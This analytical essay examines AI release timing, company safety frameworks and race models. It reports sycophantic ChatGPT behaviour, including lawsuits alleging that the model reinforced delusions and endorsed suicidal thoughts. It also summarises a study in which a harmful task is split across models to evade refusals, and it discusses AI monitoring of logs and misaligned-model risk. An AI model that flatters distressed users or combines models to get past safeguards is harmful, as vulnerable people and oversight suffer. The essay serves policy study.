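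An A/B test can measure a small benefit to most users much more easily than a grave harm to a few. If 100,000 people try a new version for a week, and it carries the 1 in 100,000 yearly risk from the earlier example, only about one such trial in 50 will include a victim. That victim might also have given the model a thumbs-up, because people may be very pleased with a chatbot that has just confirmed their delusions.

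The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The quick reversal supports the case for releasing software and watching what happens, since no carmaker could recall its cars in a day. But flattery is easy to notice, and OpenAI might not have detected a problem so soon if the update had slowly made people more dependent on the chatbot.

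Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of users have conversations in a given week that contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, although these groups overlap. Based on about 800 million weekly users, The Decoder calculated that these percentages represent 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are hard to detect because they are so rare, and that its methods flag some harmless ones.

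These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been in crisis without it, and it may have helped some of them. The added risk from a less safe model depends on how often it leads to a worse outcome, which OpenAI's post doesn't estimate. If such a model harmed one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million suicidal users, that would be 1,200 people a week, or about one in 670,000 of all users.

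The post compares models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Even so, tests aimed at a particular harm showed a large difference between the models, and by autumn 2025 OpenAI knew how to prevent many of GPT-4o's bad answers.

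The lawsuits are moving much more slowly than model development. In February 2026 a California court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be handled together in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring many of the suits, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arose from GPT-4o. The request to combine the cases describes eight of them, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

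In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a separate suit by the estate of Adams's son to run alongside the mother's case, without deciding whether its claims were true, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge in San Francisco approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. The eight states that sued in October also alleged that OpenAI tests its models too little before releasing them. On 1 December 2026, more than two and a half years after the launch of GPT-4o, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. Losing customers to Google would have affected OpenAI far sooner than these lawsuits.

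### Benefits are spread thinly too

Delaying a good model also harms people who can't be identified. Bengio and colleagues note that AI is already useful in healthcare, education and research, and that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. Someone who would have received better medical advice from a model still being tested will never know it and can't sue over it.

A count of harms has to include those that the model would prevent. Suppose that a new model with 1.2 billion users would prevent 24,000 serious harms a year and cause 12,000. Releasing it is clearly better than never releasing it, and a six-week delay would result in about 1,400 more serious harms on balance if the extra testing didn't make the model safer. The delay is worthwhile only if the testing removes more than about 12 percent of the harm the model would cause in a year. For a one-week delay,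 the threshold is only about 2 percent. If the tests are unlikely to find anything, even people who care only about the users should want the model released without delay.

When a company delays a release, users lose only the improvement over what they already have, and with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o this was probably small. OpenAI expected the change to be so subtle that it didn't announce it in advance, so users would have lost very little if it had held the update back for a week to test for sycophancy. They would presumably have lost more if it had postponed the original launch of GPT-4o.

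Delay can also hold back evidence. OpenAI argues that real-world use reveals problems its tests miss, and after the April episode it said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before everyone else. Volunteers can agree to the risk, and they might well notice a change in the model's manner, but they are much less likely to expose a rare harm. If a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users a year, a month-long trial would need 1.2 million volunteers for one expected case.

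## The claim that a rival will do it anyway

A developer can judge a release by its total risk, which covers all the harm its own model might cause, or by its added risk, which covers only the harm that wouldn't happen without the release. If rivals will release similar models anyway, the added risk can be tiny even when the total risk is large.

Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that carries more than a 1 percent yearly risk of a catastrophic attack, and its new model carries a 3 percent risk. By either standard, it has to hold the model back. Then a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker protections and a 4 percent risk. Most attackers who might have used the company's model can now use the rival's, so a second release would raise the overall risk only from 4 to 4.5 percent. The added half a percentage point is within the company's limit, even though its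 model is as dangerous as it was before the rival's release.

Added risk is still the right quantity for anyone who wants to reduce harm, which is why the break-even test uses it. If holding back a useful model protects nobody, people lose its benefits and gain nothing. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had held back its model, so the company has to guess, and it benefits from guessing that the rival would have done most of the damage.

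### An old excuse

Philosophers discussed this reasoning long before AI companies used it, often using weapons research as an example. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare and is offered a job developing it. If he declines, the job will go to another chemist who would pursue the work with more zeal. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought a theory that reaches this answer so easily is missing something, because it gives no special weight to George's own convictions.

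A developer that builds dangerous systems so that a careless competitor won't lead the field is in a similar position to George. But George has the better excuse, because filling the only vacancy keeps his zealous colleague out of the laboratory, whereas a careful AI company doesn't stop a careless one from building its own model.

Jonathan Glover took up the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. People who say this may mean that their contribution is too small to matter, or that somebody else will do the same thing if they don't. Glover answered the claim about smallness with a story about 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Troubled by this, they return and each take a single bean from every plate. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover proposed that each bandit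 is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch. (Parfit's torturers follow the same pattern.)

Dividing up the harm doesn't answer the claim that someone else will do it anyway. If another bandit would replace anyone who stays at home, the villagers lose their lunch either way. Glover accepted that this excuse could sometimes succeed if only consequences count. But he thought people relied on it too quickly because they overlook indirect effects, such as how one person's conduct influences others.

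In *When Is "Everyone's Doing It" a Moral Justification?* (1991), the business ethicist Ronald Green proposed five conditions. They mainly concern how much a manager would lose by refusing to join in, whether refusing would reduce the harm or lead others to stop, and whether joining in would help the practice spread. An AI developer can often show that it would lose a good deal. The other conditions are harder for it to meet because there are only four or five leading developers, and each helps to decide what counts as normal, whereas one firm among a thousand can plausibly say that nobody will notice what it does.

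### What the companies' policies allow

OpenAI wrote a version of the excuse into its rules in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If another frontier developer builds or releases a model with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, on four conditions:

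1. It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It acknowledges the change publicly.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than the usual competitive-disadvantage argument because OpenAI must point to something a rival has done, while the argument often rests on what a rival might do. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but this requires little if the rival has hardly any. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI puts no number on "meaningfully".

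Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions through its internal Safety Advisory Group, which considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether a dangerous model's safeguards are good enough. The four conditions don't apply to that judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but a rival's carelessness could change the outcome of a close decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

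Other developers have used different wording to similar effect. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind wrote that some protections do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a literal reading, a model cannot do this if a competitor's model already enables the same scenario.

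Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. But that version allowed looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

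In February 2026 Anthropic made that exception the organising idea of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit" to following unilaterally. The recommendations can be much stricter than the plans. For AI that can automate AI research, the company plans to log all critical development work and have AI systems check the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even a thief backed by a major state, or a company's own chief executive, couldn't use such a system to cause a catastrophe.

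Anthropic's stated reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew a firm promise based on a forecast, whereas OpenAI's clause requires a confirmed event.

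Anthropic did attach some conditions to this kind of argument, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. It defines this as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable means assuming that nothing Anthropic does will change what its rivals do. If Anthropic relies on such an analysis when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how this affected its decision, set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe its efforts to warn the public and obtain regulation. When the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the company's safety officer need the agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors.

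Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have invoked its clause so far, and OpenAI would have to announce it if it did. Anthropic has had less need to, since it has argued that the risk from its models is low in itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its section on misaligned models (models that pursue goals their makers didn't intend) on claims that the expected harm is low or that the company's protections would probably prevent it. METR, an outside evaluator, examined the risk from AI that automates research, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. The clauses will matter when a company can no longer argue that the risk from its models is low.

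### When Anthropic has promised to wait

Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. The newest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), in force since July, sets out in Appendix A three situations in which its obligations depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
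|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
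| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at the same cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The gap in the table is the case in which a competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in that case, because it has no clear lead and its competitors don't all have strong protections. This is the case that the competitive-disadvantage argument is about, and a single careless competitor is enough to create it. Tech Trenches made this objection to an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

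Uncertainty widens the gap, because both promises to delay apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about other companies' secret work. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and have to use its best judgement. It also stresses that it may pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but outsiders can't hold it to that.

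The appendix had little practical force until recently. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI capabilities are improving, or are expected by Anthropic to improve, at twice the pace they would without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automated research. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) points out that, according to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest released model does not itself meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's claim to investors was about a trend rather than a single model.

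Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was already a close call in the summer. According to Zinner and Beacon Bot, METR calculated from the unpublished version of the August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

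Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications, and it hasn't said which row of the table applies. The first row looks hard to satisfy, given Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company postponed its next training run that month, but Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and the announcement doesn't link it to the appendix.

### Rivals watch each other

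A company that knows its rivals' plans can still err by treating them as fixed. OpenAI's framework shows rivals influencing one another. OpenAI says in the footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

Amodei's theory of change, which he calls the "Race to the Top", relies on companies influencing their rivals by example. Many recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". If he is right, rivals don't go ahead regardless of what other companies do. It is therefore awkward for a company to claim both that its good example changes the industry and that its restraint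 would barely change the industry's risk.

The two claims can both be true if rivals copy practices that take little effort and ignore those that would lose them business. A new kind of report takes a few people's time, while a pause loses customers and revenue. The evidence of copying concerns procedures more than delays. A company may also adopt a practice without carrying it out fully. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither promise has fully held up in practice, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

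A company's rivals can copy its haste as well as its care. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's pursuit of more powerful AI leads others to pursue it too, and that this is a bad tradeoff if even Anthropic's standards are too low. Each model a leader releases also helps the rivals that learn from it. In these cases, a developer partly creates the competition it cites as its reason for hurrying. Researchers use formal models of races to study how strongly rivals respond, and in which direction.

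Rivals may also have their own reasons to stop. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, calls the contest a "suicide race" because a country that builds a system it can't control loses along with everyone else. A rival that believed this would not want to carry on regardless. However, the argument only persuades those who share his estimate of the danger, and a government that thinks the risk is small will still see the race as worth winning.

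### Earlier, and more of them

Even if a company can't influence its rival, its own release can still do harm by bringing the danger forward. Suppose a careless rival will release a model in six months that lets criminals carry out two major cyberattacks a month that they couldn't manage before. If the company releases an equally dangerous model today, criminals can carry out 12 extra attacks before the rival's model is released. The company may be right that its release makes no difference from the seventh month onwards, but it has still contributed to those 12 attacks.

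The months before the rival arrives also give people time to prepare. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports Anthropic's claim that delaying its training run helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The figure is the company's own and doesn't show how serious the issues were. Still, if defenders can do useful work in six weeks, a danger that arrives six weeks later may also be smaller. Delay could instead increase the danger if the new model is the best tool for finding the flaws and defenders get to use it first.

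A second dangerous system can also add to the risk from the first. In the example at the start, a rival's model carried a 4 percent risk and the company's model added only half a point, because attackers needed just one model. Now suppose the danger is a developer losing control of its own system. The rival's system might fail because of a mistake in its training, and the company's because of a different one. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.96 × 0.97, or about 6.9 percent, so the company has added 2.9 points, almost all of its model's 3 percent risk. "They will do it anyway" is therefore a much better excuse for releasing a model that attackers could replace with another than for building one that its developer might lose control of.

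The excuse is weaker than it looks even with attackers, because someone who fails to get past one company's protections can try another's, and each additional model offers a new chance of success. Attackers can also combine models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, 2024) shows that an attacker can split a harmful task, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and the easy but plainly harmful parts to a weaker model that doesn't. Together the two can complete work that neither would complete alone. A developer that tests only its own model, and compares it only with a rival's, will miss the risk from using them together.

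### The ratchet

Judging each release by its added risk becomes more dangerous when every company does it in turn. Suppose the riskiest model on the market carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and developers accept a new model if its risk is at most a fifth higher. The next release can then carry a 1.2 percent risk. That becomes the new baseline, so the one after it can carry 1.44 percent. By the fifth release the permitted risk is about 2.5 times the original, and by the tenth it is more than six times, even though no developer exceeded the previous level by more than a fifth.

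Risk can increase without any company weakening its safeguards. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than its rival applies to safeguards, but risk also depends on what the model can do. A much more capable model with slightly better protections can be more dangerous than the rival's model. OpenAI's separate condition on overall risk is meant to cover this case, but a company could judge each successive increase too small to be "meaningful".

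A fixed starting point would stop the ratchet. If developers measured every model against the original 1 percent, the fifth release could carry no more than 1.2 percent, the same as the first. Both companies already use fixed starting points to judge some dangers. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic sets its threshold for novel weapons relative to a world with only the AI models of 2023. A competitor's latest release therefore can't change whether a model counts as dangerous in these respects, but it can still change how much protection the company thinks a dangerous model needs.

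### Is a conditional promise enough?

Defenders of Anthropic's change start with the argument that a lone pause might achieve little. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined the company, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he would have the whole world pause if it were up to him, but was less sure about a partial pause, in which some developers stop and others carry on. If the careful developers stop, they may lose researchers and influence they could have used to make everyone safer.

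An unconditional promise can also distort a company's judgement, because the company has a strong motive to conclude that it hasn't reached the line. Anthropic faced this problem two weeks before the change, when it announced that its latest model did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. In the same statement, recorded in the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. A company that expects to keep operating whether or not it crosses the line can be more candid about the danger, but it is also under less pressure to reduce it.

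Critics reply that a commitment is useful because it still holds when keeping it becomes difficult. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The loss of trust also affects competition, because a rival that might have slowed down in return has less reason to believe the next promise.

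Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the abandoned commitments in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices the company had made, including holding back Mythos for months and filtering biological questions unusually aggressively. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these were substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic sometimes restrains itself without having promised to, but Calvin's complaint is that the company is no longer obliged to do so.

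Calvin also listed a remark by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If that were true, a careful company would have a powerful reason to keep up with its rivals whatever they did. But Amodei himself writes that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. A company that fell from first to second would then lose only some of its influence over safety, which is a much weaker reason to match a careless rival.

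Acting alone, Anthropic currently waits 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors, while Amodei recommends that every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Fear of rivals presumably explains some of the difference, but he also says that Anthropic's wait may get longer.

It is hard to tell how much Amodei's position depends on rivals. He gives three reasons against pausing AI development: authoritarian states might get there first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first is about rivals. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If Amodei would oppose even that, a guarantee that every rival would stop wouldn't persuade him to stop too.

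## What models of races show

Developers who drop a safeguard because of their rivals often claim they have no choice. The claim is strongest if dropping it is best for them whatever their rivals do, and weaker if it is best only when their rivals drop it too.

In an invented example, two firms compete for a prize worth 100. They are equally likely to win if both keep a safeguard or both drop it, but a firm that drops it alone wins 80 percent of the time. The risk of a disaster is zero if both keep the safeguard, 20 percent if one drops it and 25 percent if both do. A disaster hurts both firms equally, whoever caused it. The table gives each firm's expected winnings minus its expected loss from a disaster.

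| | Disaster costs each firm 100 | Disaster costs each firm 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the safeguard | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one drops it | 60 for that firm, 0 for the other | 40 for that firm, −20 for the other |
| Both drop it | 25 each | 0 each |

When a disaster costs 100, a firm does better by dropping the safeguard whatever its rival does. It gets 60 instead of 50 if the rival keeps its safeguard, and 25 instead of 0 if the rival drops it. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms have little reason to trust each other's promises because each would gain by breaking its own.

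When a disaster costs 200, a firm whose rival keeps the safeguard gets 50 by keeping it too and 40 by dropping it. If the rival drops it, the firm gets −20 by keeping it and 0 by dropping it. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. In one, both firms keep the safeguard, and in the other, both drop it. A firm should keep the safeguard if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to keep it.

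A worse disaster therefore makes the firms more careful. They face a prisoner's dilemma if the loss from a disaster is below 150, and a trust dilemma if it is between 150 and 600. Above 600, each would keep the safeguard even if the other dropped it. The upper threshold is so high because the second firm to drop the safeguard raises the probability of disaster by only 5 percentage points. If it didn't raise the probability at all, it would face the same risk whether or not it dropped the safeguard, so the size of the loss wouldn't affect its choice. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses similar reasoning to explain why the United States and China are investing faster in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe.

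### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) presents an early model of an AI race in which taking fewer precautions directly helps a team get ahead. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

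A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in another team's place is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

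s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Extra teams and extra enmity make the race more dangerous. A wider range of skill makes it safer, because precautions are then less likely to decide who wins.

Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when the full range of skill matters twice as much as the full range of precautions (μ = 2):

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
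|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information makes these races more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks, and so will a leader that knows a rival is close behind. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster, and it takes full precautions only once its lead reaches 1. In this model, a large enough lead leads to full precautions, as people who want to get further ahead before slowing down would hope.

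However, adding teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Public information isn't always worse either. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states competing over a dangerous military technology, and finds that public information is usually less risky than private information. States that learn about each other may compete less if they find they are far apart, or drastically reduce safety if they find they are close.

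The results of Armstrong and colleagues depend on the assumption that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. Teams in their model also choose only once, so they cannot reward a rival's caution or punish its haste. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a careful team protects everyone by winning. This assumption favours the careful leader's case for hurrying as much as any model could.

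Even so, the teams aren't always forced to cut safety. Five teams would take full precautions with μ at only 1 if each regarded a rival's success as one fifth as bad as a disaster. This ratio, called enmity, puts a number on the premise that losing the race would be a grave loss. Anyone who uses the competitive-disadvantage argument has to say how high enmity is for the public as well as for the developer.

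### When a laggard gambles

States and companies can often wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes this option in a model of two rival states. Each state's knowledge grows by chance over time, and in every period the state can wait or deploy some version of the technology. A more powerful version gives it a better chance of a decisive advantage, but also a greater chance of causing a disaster that strikes both states. Each state would most like to win, and would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

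A laggard that is fairly close behind and dreads losing is willing to cut corners on safety, because a gamble is its best chance of winning. The danger falls if it then draws level, so a neck-and-neck race can be safer than one with a desperate state just behind the leader. A laggard that is far behind, or that could tolerate losing, does not cut corners unless it catches up.

In this model, a leader is justified in hurrying to forestall a more reckless rival only if the rival is close enough to have a chance of winning and hostile enough to take it. If the rival would have waited, hurrying creates danger without preventing any.

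Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can raise the overall risk, because states that were avoiding the most powerful version may decide that it has become safe enough to use. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk.

### Restraint without a regulator

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The risk may grow with the distance above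 it, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

A firm's profits rise at rate α as its own capability grows and fall at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Consider two firms that are tied exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, moving only as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate. The hazard works in the opposite direction, because a firm that may lose everything this year has less reason to value next year's profits. Both firms do better by pacing when

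effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise over time.

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, and time measured in years, racing firms' profits grow by about 10 percent a year and pacing firms' by about 5 percent. Pacing is better if the effective hazard is at least 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster each year. If the firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, pacing is worth ten times their current annual profit. Racing is worth 14.3 times that profit at a hazard of 2 percent, 10 times at 5 percent and 7.7 times at 8 percent.

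These firms consider only their own profits. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, both would prefer to race, although the chance of a disaster within ten years would be 33 percent, which the public might not consider modest.

There is also an upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, because a firm may have to decide what to do about a rival that never slows down. A leader that slows down gives up growth of (1 − g)α from its own capability while its rival keeps advancing. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, this cutoff is 0.15, and the model has three regions:

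| Effective hazard | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent a year | Only racing |
| 5 to 15 percent | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15 percent | Only pacing |

The invented firms described at the start followed the same pattern as the disaster grew worse. In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race forever. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader with a small lead gets 1.5 percent less by slowing down than by racing immediately if it expects its rival to keep racing, but it does better by slowing down if it expects the rival to do the same after catching up. The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing.

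Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. At g = 0.8, the lower cutoff in the example falls from 5 to 2 percent a year. Patience also helps when the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, since patient firms care more about the greater danger later. But pacing is harder to start once firms are far above the threshold. They would have to forgo growth for a long time while remaining in danger, so the leader prefers to keep growing.

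The threat of a renewed race deters cheating only if firms can detect the cheating. In one version of the model, a firm's capability stays secret until it deploys the system after a fixed lag. If the lag is a year and g is 0.5, a cheating firm can gain a lead of half a year's full-speed work before its rival notices. In the worked example with a constant hazard of 6 percent a year, firms keep pacing only if the lag is at most about one year. At 8 percent, the lag can be up to about three years. At exactly 5 percent, racing is already worth as much as pacing, so pacing fails with any lag.

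Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend revealing internal progress before deployment, perhaps through outside evaluators working inside the companies. One might infer the opposite from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams became more reckless when they knew more. The models differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. A developer can be frightened into cutting corners when it sees that a rival is close, but it can be careful when it sees that the rival is keeping its side of a bargain. A company that wants its rivals to be careful has to disclose how fast it is working as well as how capable its models are.

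The result depends on the firms' ability to watch and respond to each other. In the model, they also know the hazard, and safety improves at the same speed whatever they do. If careful firms produced most of the safety research and fell behind careless ones, the threshold might rise more slowly, and pacing would be harder to sustain.

### How much competition adds

Gan estimates how much the choices of competing labs differ from what they would choose together. He models three labs as they progress from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, devotes 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous stages.

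At the end of the race, each of the three labs keeps a business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as one such business. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

In the model, racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent. Even a common rule that delayed them by 12 months would reduce it to 47 percent.

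These inputs are scenario values, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the strength of the contest to match. The model shows what follows if a race is that fast and that dangerous, but it isn't evidence that the actual race is.

In Gan's model, the labs rush because they are competing for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger (an externality). Gan then removes these two causes one at a time.

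| Forces at work | Computing power devoted to research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The two shares average 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the externality amplify each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same chance at the prize.

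The split also depends on how dangerous the race is. When Gan recalculated with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's share was 69 percent if he removed it first, 20 percent if he removed it second, and 44 percent on average. If that chance is below about 12 percent, no contest strength fits the model, because discounting and the externality alone would push the labs past the speed he assumed. For a less dangerous technology, making labs pay for the harm they cause might therefore do more than making the race less competitive.

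### What one careful lab achieves

In Gan's model of three labs, if one lab slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction from binding all three labs to the rule. Most of the drop occurs because the slower lab itself adds less to the danger. Gan's equations imply that the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if the other two labs did not react.

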